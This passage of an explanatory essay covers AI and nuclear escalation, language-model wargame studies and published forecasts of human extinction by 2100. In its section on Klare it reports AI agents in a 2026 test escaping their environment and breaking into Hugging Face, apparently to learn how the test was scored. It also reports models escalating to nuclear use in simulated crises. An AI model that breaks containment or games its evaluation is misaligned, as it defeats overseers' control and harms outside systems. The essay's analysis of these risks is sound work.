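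His main worry is escalation. Share-trading programs have sometimes reacted to one another so fast that prices collapsed before anyone understood why, and two automated armed forces might start a "flash war" in the same way. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices swing too much, but no one has the authority to halt a war.

The comparison with trading has limits because weapons, unlike shares, have to travel. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres, however fast it makes decisions, and a damaged army needs days to bring up more ammunition. Those delays give leaders chances to stop. The analogy fits cyberwarfare better because nothing physical has to move, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously there.

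Global Challenges Foundation (2025) goes further, claiming that AI has already transformed warfare and is making human judgement marginal. Minab gives this some support. But as long as most drones have pilots and people approve targets, a battlefield singularity remains a forecast. If it takes several decades, as Scharre estimates, it would still happen well before 2100.

Speed can also help leaders. If software cuts the time needed to analyse a threat from ten minutes to two, they can use the remaining eight to think or to telephone the other side, but only if their own forces wait for their decision.

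### False alarms and the Petrov incident

Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms will soon kill a million people, but they judge AI combined with nuclear weapons to be considerably more dangerous, though their conclusion is about global catastrophe rather than extinction. They describe six hypothetical scenarios in which AI "in, around, or against" nuclear weapons makes escalation more likely. For example, AI might misread a warning sensor, mislead the intelligence officers who brief a president, or help one state find another's missiles.

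The best-known false alarm happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had instructions to report the attack to his superiors. He correctly judged that the system had failed and did not report an attack, partly because he had what he called a "funny feeling" and partly because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

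Rodriguez writes that if Petrov had reported a launch, his report would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. That is a guess about how his superiors would have reacted, and they could have doubted the alarm for the same reason he did.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why his reasoning was good. Suppose the system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm is then worth believing only if an attack was already fairly likely:

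| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | The same, if it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 17% |

The last column assumes that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. In a crisis, an officer who looked only at the sensor would be 91% sure of an attack, but would think the alarm was probably false after considering how rarely real attacks begin this way.

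An AI system could do the same arithmetic if its designers gave it the right inputs, but nobody has good data for those inputs. Scharre points out that engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but no one has data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test a warning system. If such a system reported a 70% chance of an attack, officers could not know whether the figure was accurate, and the system's explanation might not match how it had reached the number.

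The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s. Its VRYAN system was meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as growing blood bank stocks and senior leaders' movements. Scharre says that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so they sent in bad information. A better computer would not have fixed this, because it would have received the same information.

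None of this proves that people are safer than machines. Another officer on duty that night might have followed the instructions, and an AI that compared several independent sensors might raise fewer false alarms. Automation would be most dangerous if it removed the person who can notice that an alarm makes no sense.

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a spring 2026 intelligence report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed American personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the cargo, received a wrong answer, and then used AI again to turn that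 answer into a standard intelligence report. Readers were used to trusting documents in that format, and nothing in the report showed them how weak the evidence was.

The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* claims that the mistake almost started World War III. CNN's source said only that it "almost started a war", and many more decisions would have had to follow the boarding of one ship before a nuclear exchange. It is more worrying that officials caught the error so late. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, several of them told CNN that the US government has no single standard for checking AI output and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it.

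### Threats to nuclear forces that seemed secure

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after an attack. States hide them on submarines and mobile launchers. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that AI could weaken confidence in these forces and that cyberattacks could threaten their command systems. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first strike might fire them early in a crisis.

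Finding most of the weapons would not be enough for the attacker. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and its rival attacks them all at once. If each attack independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destroying all ten is about 0.1%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 35%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all ten, the rival would need each attack to have about a 99% chance of success. It would also have to deal with land-based missiles.

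The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A new sensor that could find one submarine might find all of them, so a single discovery could raise the risk from negligible to severe. A false rumour that a rival had such a sensor could also be dangerous, because a government can't recall its submarines and test them against a secret technology, and so might act on the rumour.

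### Fear of a rival's lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a state might attack before its rival's advantage is complete. To see why it might, suppose a government has a 50% chance of winning a war this year but expects only a 10% chance in five years, once its rival has better AI. Suppose also that victory is worth 100 points to the government and that any war does it 20 points of damage. On average, fighting now is worth 30 points, while fighting in five years would be worth minus 10, so the rival could then demand nearly everything without a fight. Unless the rival can credibly promise not to, war now looks better than waiting.

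Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack early. If retaliation raised the losses from war to 1,000 points, fighting now would be worth minus 950, and even a humiliating peace would be better. The incentive is therefore strongest if AI also undermines deterrence, because a government might then believe it could win without suffering retaliation.

Leaders may also misjudge which side is stronger. Scharre notes that a state can count a rival's aircraft and tanks but cannot easily measure the quality of the rival's software. If both sides think their own drone swarm is better, fighting is the surest way to find out which one is right. He adds that people often trust new automation too much, as some early users of Tesla's driver-assistance system did, with fatal results.

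But Scharre also sees ways AI could make war less likely. Better surveillance makes it harder to prepare a surprise attack. American intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine and shared their findings with European allies. In Ukraine, drones now spot troops gathering for an assault, which is one reason the front hardly moves. Surveillance did not prevent the invasion, though, and the same sensors that expose an army could expose a nuclear missile launcher. Scharre does not claim to know which effect will be stronger.

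### Wargames with language models

Researchers have tested what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do when they advise or play a government in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera and colleagues, tested them in simulations with invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in no predictable pattern. Some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

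In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was not deliberate.

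Each model played 14 sides. The table shows the share of them in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases out of 42. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents, in which the program increased an already extreme action. With so few games, a zero is weak reassurance, because a model that started all-out wars 19% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of starting none in 14 attempts.

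Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Commentators oversimplified the results. Marcus (2026), in *Code Red for Humanity?*, repeated a report that the models "went for the nuclear option" in 95% of cases, a phrase that could mean anything from an alert to the end of civilisation. In Payne's data, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but all-out war was rare.

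Jensen and colleagues used a much larger test with shorter questions. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, giving 380,560 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using force, either conventional or nuclear.

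Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the countries' policies.

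The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked the same program twice might receive conflicting advice.

### Why a game may not predict a command post

Payne's games and the test by Jensen and colleagues appear to conflict, partly because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over a whole game, still far below the 64% to 86% he observed. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models were playing to win and sometimes faced a final defeat on a known date.

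Conditions in a real command post differ from those in both tests. Real leaders can consult allies, ask for more information or send a private message, but the larger test's fixed options included none of these. When its designers let models reject the listed options in a small sample, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to a listed one. The models' decisions put no real citizens at risk, and nobody would punish the models for a bad one. The larger test also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether its 23% rate of nuclear threats or use is higher or lower than a group of generals would produce. New versions have since replaced most of the models tested, and a military system with its own instructions and data may behave differently from any of them.

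The tests may also miss the main danger, which is that people will follow an AI's advice without questioning it. Seven governments have promised not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so AI is more likely to influence that decision by advising the people who make it. Rivera and colleagues expected decision-makers to rely more and more on such advice, until they followed it with little thought and in effect left the decision to the program. The behaviour of some staff before the Minab strike fits that prediction better than the results of any game do. Researchers could usefully test it by giving officers faulty AI advice in a simulated crisis and recording how often they overruled it.

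### Klare and the agents that exceeded their instructions

Michael Klare, a writer on war and technology, argued in *The Future of AI Is War* (Klare, 2023) that computers killing people had become "a distinct possibility". His *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) maps the pathways to human extinction, beginning with loss of control. He argues that a superintelligent AI would have its own aspirations and no loyalty to its makers, so it would pursue its own interests even where they conflicted with human ones.

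His main evidence is that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond what their developers had authorised during tests in 2026. He describes a case in which OpenAI set agents to carry out cyberattacks inside a closed test environment, and they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a real online library of AI models.

The incident shows that a leading developer could fail to contain its agents, but it is weaker evidence that the agents had aspirations of their own. METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that it seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. That is closer to cheating in an exam than to rebellion, although cheating on this scale could still do great damage. The writer Richard Seymour, quoted in The Nation, objects that talk of machines with their own will hides the human purposes built into them.

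The most relevant lesson for military systems concerns cyberwarfare. Suppose a government used AI agents to probe a rival's communications and ordered them to avoid nuclear systems. If the agents strayed into the rival's nuclear command network, the rival's officers might mistake the intrusion for the start of a first strike. This could happen without anyone intending an attack, and without the agents having superhuman intelligence or controlling any weapons.

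The agents in these incidents broke into computers connected to the internet, not nuclear command systems, so the incidents do not show that an AI could launch nuclear weapons. RAND considered the safeguards on nuclear command systems sufficient for now. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that scenarios of AI wiping out humanity "just don't really hold water". The newspaper also reports that many AI researchers see the danger as people using AI against their enemies.

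### Safeguards and their limits

Armed forces have their own reasons to be cautious about automation. Scharre describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which commanders want nuclear weapons always to work when a leader authorises their use and never to work otherwise. Automation might help with the first requirement but would make the second harder to guarantee. Scharre also says senior American officers strongly believe in keeping a human "in the loop", although this is not official policy for weapons in general.

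The nuclear pledges cover only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could keep its pledge and still rely on AI for warnings, intelligence and lists of options. A president who had ten minutes to respond to an AI's warning would formally be in control but would have little basis for disagreeing with it.

A government might also see an advantage in giving up control. In experiments that Payne cites, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less power to call them off. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could find such systems attractive.

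AI companies can refuse some military uses, but governments may not accept the refusal. In February 2026, Hegseth was reportedly demanding unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Marcus links this dispute to the use of AI for mass surveillance and for guiding autonomous weapons.

Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because the weapons are too useful. He would prefer military equivalents of the stock exchanges' circuit breakers. For example, rivals might agree to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks and to make their drones hold fire while leaders talk. Such an agreement would be harder to verify than earlier arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but a government could change its drones' software the day after an inspection.

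## Putting a probability on extinction by 2100

Published estimates of the danger to humanity this century run from less than 0.1% to 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters answered different questions. Some gave odds for the death of everyone, some for the end of civilisation, and some for extinction by a single cause such as nuclear war. To compare two estimates, a reader has to know which outcome and period each one covers.

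### Rees, the Oxford survey and Ord

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the century. Later writers have often misreported this as a 50% chance of human extinction, but civilisation could collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Rees's worries also went beyond weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the book on accidental disasters and on the danger that technology might speed up environmental damage until the environment became uninhabitable. The fifty-fifty figure was Rees's personal judgement, not a calculation.

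In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. For single causes, the medians were 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars together and 1% for nuclear war. These figures can't be added together, because some causes overlap. A war fought with nanotechnology weapons, for example, belongs under two of the headings. People who attend such a conference probably worry more about catastrophe than other scientists do, so the 19% figure is better evidence of what that audience thought than of expert opinion in general.

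In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. New Space Economy (2026) lists the main parts of that estimate: one in 10 for AI that is not aligned with human aims, one in 30 for engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. AI therefore accounts for 60% of the total and nuclear war for less than 1%, so "one in six" is a poor figure to quote for the danger from nuclear weapons. If the risk were the same every year, one in six over a century would be about 13% from 2026 to 2100.

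### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute collected far more detailed estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Corsa Online's *Investigadores estiman el riesgo de extinción humana para el año 2100*. Participants made forecasts alone and in groups, for 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

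| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | About 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI specialists) | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.19%; 0.55% among specialists | 0.074% |

The 0.55% figure, or about one in 180, comes from a group that Corsa Online calls "military strategists", apparently meaning the specialists in nuclear risk. The superforecasters' estimate is about one in 1,350. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 lies between the two, as does the lower end of Clare's range of 0.1% to 1% for extinction through war of any kind.

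Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for catastrophe gives a rough idea of what the group thought about premise E. For AI, the specialists' answers imply a 25% chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and the superforecasters' answers imply 18%. These figures are approximate because a ratio of two medians is not the median of each person's own ratio. The groups differed more than fivefold on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, but only slightly on how likely such a catastrophe was to leave no survivors.

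Both ratios look high given the physical evidence, which suggests that the last survivors are very hard to reach. They make more sense if most participants were imagining an AI that kept hunting people after the first attack, rather than a war that ended when one side gave up. If so, the tournament's AI figures should not be used as estimates of the risk from weapons under human control.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

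The organisers wanted participants to persuade one another. According to Corsa Online, people could win a reward for changing the mind of someone in the other group, and more money for accurately predicting other participants' answers. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely.

The second reward was for predicting other people's answers, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction. But participants could predict those answers perfectly without learning anything about the danger, so the reward gave them little reason to revise their own beliefs.

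The groups also started from different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters tend to begin with how often similar things have happened, and humanity has outlived every past forecast of its end. Specialists tend to begin with a mechanism, such as an AI that seeks power, and ask what could stop it. Neither kind of evidence does much to persuade the other group, because superforecasters have seen many persuasive stories fail and specialists tend to think the danger is new.

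Specialists may also be a self-selected group. Corsa Online reports that in every field, those with special knowledge of a risk rated it higher than other experts did. The specialists may know more, or people who were already worried about a risk may have been more likely to choose a career studying it. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much. The participants identified events by 2030 that should change people's minds, but even the best of these was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that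 AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do so much harm, which is closely related to premise A.

Shorter-term forecasts offer a partial test of the forecasters' accuracy. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2022, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the AI specialists 8.6%. For the results that AI models achieved on three other benchmarks by mid-2025, the superforecasters' probabilities ranged from 7% to 20%, and the specialists' from 21% to 44%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

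A reader who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI should now give the specialists more weight. Based on the Olympiad result alone, the specialists would get about 79% of the weight and the other group 21%, in proportion to the probability each had given that result. But the results test only premise A, not whether anyone could build a weapon capable of killing everyone or whether people would survive it. Across all the questions that had been resolved, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups and no clear link between a person's accuracy and their forecast of extinction.

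Superforecasters do consider serious harm from AI likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while the median expert gave 62% and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about how likely a serious disaster is to lead to human extinction.

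### Surveys and individual claims of 2025 and 2026

In the same survey, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another assuming that it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
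|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts judged a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The comparison probably understates how much premise A matters to them, because the scenarios describe only the years to 2030. Someone answering for the slow scenario could still expect progress to accelerate sharply in 2040. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

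A forecaster who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would put the chance of a catastrophe at 4%. Multiplying this by the rough ratios from the tournament, 18% and 25%, gives a 0.7% to 1% chance of extinction.

On Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, the chance of human extinction by 2100 stood at about 1% in late 2025. This agrees with the superforecasters' figure from the tournament, but it is only partly independent evidence, because many Metaculus users forecast in the same way as superforecasters. The scoring also favours low answers, because forecasters who said 0% would not be alive to lose points if they were wrong.

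Another recent survey used a much lower threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, organised by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an event could qualify without killing anyone.

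Some people inside the AI industry give far higher estimates. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution and a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity at 50%. He expects the outcome to be decided within the next two to ten years. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic, has warned of catastrophe before 2030.

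Both men know the technology well, so their concern about premise A is worth taking seriously, but this gives them no special knowledge of how disease reaches remote islands or how shelters are stocked. Newspapers have little reason to report on a researcher who stays in the job and thinks the risk is 1%, so a collection of press statements will lean towards the highest estimates. A survey avoids that particular bias if it publishes everyone's answers.

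### What the Lancet Commission modelled

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people convened by the medical journal, presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The World Health Summit's programme entry, *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, describes the findings as a framework for deciding which threats to act on first, but many headlines presented them as a forecast of extinction.

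The commission mainly measured how many healthy years of life people would lose to illness, disability or early death. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission modelled a best and a worst case for each of 17 threats over 75 years. Holding global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C, for example, would save 1.89 billion healthy years.

To get on the list, a threat had to involve the loss of more than a billion life years, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview with the commission's co-chair. Governments also had to be able to do something about it. The commission excluded meteors, and left out mirror life because it was too early to include. The finding that only two threats have "extinction potential" therefore applies only to the 17 on the list.

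The two threats are nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the reasons. A nuclear war could cause famine in every region, including those far from the fighting. AI could help people design biological weapons, it could operate nuclear weapons autonomously, or it could escape human control and seek to eliminate humanity. The last of these does not require a malicious person, so the label "malicious use" is too narrow. Most of the other 15 threats, such as obesity, air pollution and low levels of education, shorten lives over decades while people go on having children.

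The case that nuclear war belongs in this group is weaker than the case that it would be a catastrophe. Rzeczpospolita reports that such a war would immediately kill about 133 million people, less than 2% of humanity, so extinction would require the resulting famine to kill nearly everyone else. In the most severe famine scientists have modelled for present arsenals, about a billion people survive.

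The commission also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. None of the close calls led to a nuclear war, but 21 cases are too few to show that the next one won't. Even if each had carried a 13% chance of war, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 21 without one. Close calls happened once every three years on average, and at that rate there would be about 25 more by 2100. The record is consistent with a risk of either 1% or 13% per close call, but the chance that at least one of those 25 led to war would be 22% at the lower risk and 97% at the higher.

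The commission estimated a loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years from malicious AI by 2100. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* notes that this number is theoretical because no global malicious AI event has happened, whereas the estimate for obesity is based on more data. CNN describes the two losses as about the same, but Rzeczpospolita puts the loss from obesity at 23.1 billion years.

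A total of this kind cannot be converted back into a probability of extinction. If people have an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them, the death of all 8.3 billion would remove 332 billion healthy years, and a 3% chance of it would produce an average loss of about 10 billion. But the average loss would be about the same if an event were certain to kill 260 million people, or had a 10% chance of killing 2.6 billion, even if the chance of extinction were zero.

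It is also unclear whether the AI estimate rests on new forecasts. CNN reports that the commission worked with various forecasters, whose estimates of an AI catastrophe showed "wide divergence". That is equally consistent with a new survey and with reuse of forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Until the source is clear, the commission's figure can't be counted as independent confirmation of the tournament's forecasts. The Lancet's editorial calls the likelihood of both dangers low, and Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* says the assessment does not predict that either will happen.

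### Building a number from the premises

None of these figures shows how a forecaster got from the evidence to the answer. Putting a probability on each of the five premises makes it possible to show each step of that reasoning. The table illustrates this with two sets of conditional probabilities, one cautious and one alarmed, neither of which is an estimate.

| Premise, given the ones before it | Cautious | Alarmed | Result if only this premise moves from cautious to alarmed |
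|---|---|---|---|
| A: technology accelerates sharply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27% |
| B: a weapon able to kill everyone becomes possible | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35% |
| C: somebody builds and fields it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| D: somebody or something uses it at full scale | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30% |
| E: nobody survives | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75% |
| All five multiplied | 0.15% | About 10% | |

The cautious and alarmed forecasters differ by a factor of less than 2.5 on each of the first four premises, and neither's figures for those premises sound extreme. But the differences multiply, so their results differ by a factor of 67.

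In this example, E changes the result most, because its alarmed figure is five times its cautious one. Any premise with as wide a range would have the same effect, and the real uncertainty may well be greatest at B. Nuclear weapons and drone swarms look far from able to kill everyone at present, and the worst biological and self-copying weapons are hypothetical. A reader who therefore lowered B from 0.3 to 0.01 would cut the cautious result from 0.15% to 0.005%. Someone impressed by mirror bacteria, or by the arsenals that Shulman thinks a richer world could afford, might stay at 0.7.

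Premise A can raise the result much less. The cautious forecaster already puts it at 0.5, so certainty about acceleration would only double the answer, to 0.3%. For this forecaster, a discovery about weapons or shelters could matter more than news about AI models, which gets most of the public attention.

A reader undecided between the two columns could take the midpoint of each pair and multiply the midpoints, which gives about 2%, or average the two final results, which gives about 5%. Multiplying the midpoints is right if errors at different premises are unrelated. Averaging the final results is right if either all the cautious figures are correct or all the alarmed figures are. The truth is probably between these cases, because someone who has underestimated AI at premise A has probably also underestimated what AI could invent at premise B.

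### Adding another route to extinction

The calculation leaves out wars fought in a world where technology never accelerates. The way to include them is to sort all futures into those where premise A is true and those where it is false:

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(extinction given A) + P(not A) × P(extinction given not A)

In the cautious column, extinction has a 0.3% chance if A is true. Suppose it has a 0.02% chance if A is false, perhaps because governments build very large arsenals anyway. The total is then 0.5 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 0.02%, or 0.16%. No case is counted twice, because A cannot be both true and false.

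Adding the probabilities of routes that can occur in the same future can count some futures twice. For example, out of 10,000 possible futures, a war between states might kill everyone in 15, which is the cautious 0.15%, and an AI acting for itself might cause extinction in 20. If the AI does so in eight of those 20 by starting a war between states, both counts include the same eight futures. The total is then 27 futures, or 0.27%, not 35. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this problem by putting each case in the first category that fits.

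Adding figures from surveys can cause the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters can hardly imagine a path to catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Such a forecaster might count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning under AI, nuclear war or both. The tournament's 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war may overlap in this way, so their sum is at best an upper limit. The two figures also come from different specialists.

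### How one observation changes the number

Clare used the long peace to revise his view of the risk of war, and a forecaster can revise a premise in the same way. The simplest method is to use odds. Suppose that by 2035 new medicines, materials and machines are reaching the market at three times the old rate, and that this is four times as likely if premise A is true as if it is false. The cautious forecaster's odds on A start at one to one and become four to one, which is a probability of 0.8. The chance of extinction then rises from 0.15% to 0.24%.

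Equally strong evidence about survival would change the estimate more. Suppose that in a series of trials, unarmed attackers repeatedly get past the defences of remote settlements, and that this result is four times as likely if premise E is true as if it is false. The odds of E would rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or from a probability of 10% to 31%, and the chance of extinction would roughly triple, to 0.46%. If the defences held instead, and that result were four times as likely with E false, the chance of extinction would fall to 0.04%.

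Some observations affect several premises at once. The rush of new medicines might also mean better vaccines and faster detection of disease. If that halved E from 0.1 to 0.05 while A rose to 0.8, the chance of extinction would be 0.12%, slightly lower than before the acceleration. A forecaster who updated only A would have raised the estimate when it should have fallen.

An event that was very likely whether or not A is true should hardly change the probability of A. For example, another AI model might break a record on a coding test. If this was 95% likely if A is true and 90% likely if A is false, the odds on A rise by only about 6%.

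### Errors and how to spot them

Reports on the Lancet Commission contain several of the usual mistakes. Magyar Nemzet's *Tudósok kiszámolták, mikor végezhet az emberiséggel az atomháború és a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) says that scientists have calculated *when* nuclear war and AI could finish off humanity. The commission set 2100 as the end of its study period and did not calculate a date for extinction. When a headline gives a date, readers can check whether it is the forecast or only the last year the researchers considered.

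*The Lancet* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the 15 other threats as leading to death or loss of health for more than a billion people. The commission's threshold was a billion life *years*, which would equal 25 million deaths if each person who died lost 40 healthy years. A death toll is a warning sign when the study measured its results in years.

Newspapers disagree about the source of another figure. Magyar Nemzet reports that industry insiders put the chance of AI causing extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Rzeczpospolita reports more than 10% as Anthropic's official estimate. CNN quotes a warning of a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity" from the company's share offering, but the warning contains no percentage. When two reports credit the same figure to different people, neither is good evidence until someone finds the original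 statement.

Summaries can also easily drop a forecast's conditions. The 2026 survey puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% *if* AI progresses rapidly by 2030. A writer could shorten this to "experts see a 10% chance that AI kills us all", which omits the condition and the possibility that people survive the catastrophe. Words such as "if", "at least" and "up to" in the original question usually show what a summary has left out.

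Other errors arise when forecasters build the number, and readers can often find them by asking for the separate inputs:

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Using today's probability for a later premise | The chance of full-scale use is the same whether or not the weapon exists |
| Leaving out survival | The calculation ends when the weapon is used |
| Counting a future under two routes | The causes add up to more than the forecaster's own total |
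| Leaning one way at every step | Each input sits at the high or low end of its range |
| Treating related forecasts as independent | Several estimates come from the same forecasters or data |
| Choosing inputs to fit the answer | The forecaster gave the total first and cannot say what would change it |

False precision is harder to notice. The 0.38% figure is the middle answer from a group whose members disagreed, but it looks like a measurement. The cautious 0.15% above has the same problem. If each of its five inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were unrelated, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about five. It would be more accurate to give a range of 0.03% to 0.7%, and even this range assumes that the five premises describe the danger correctly.
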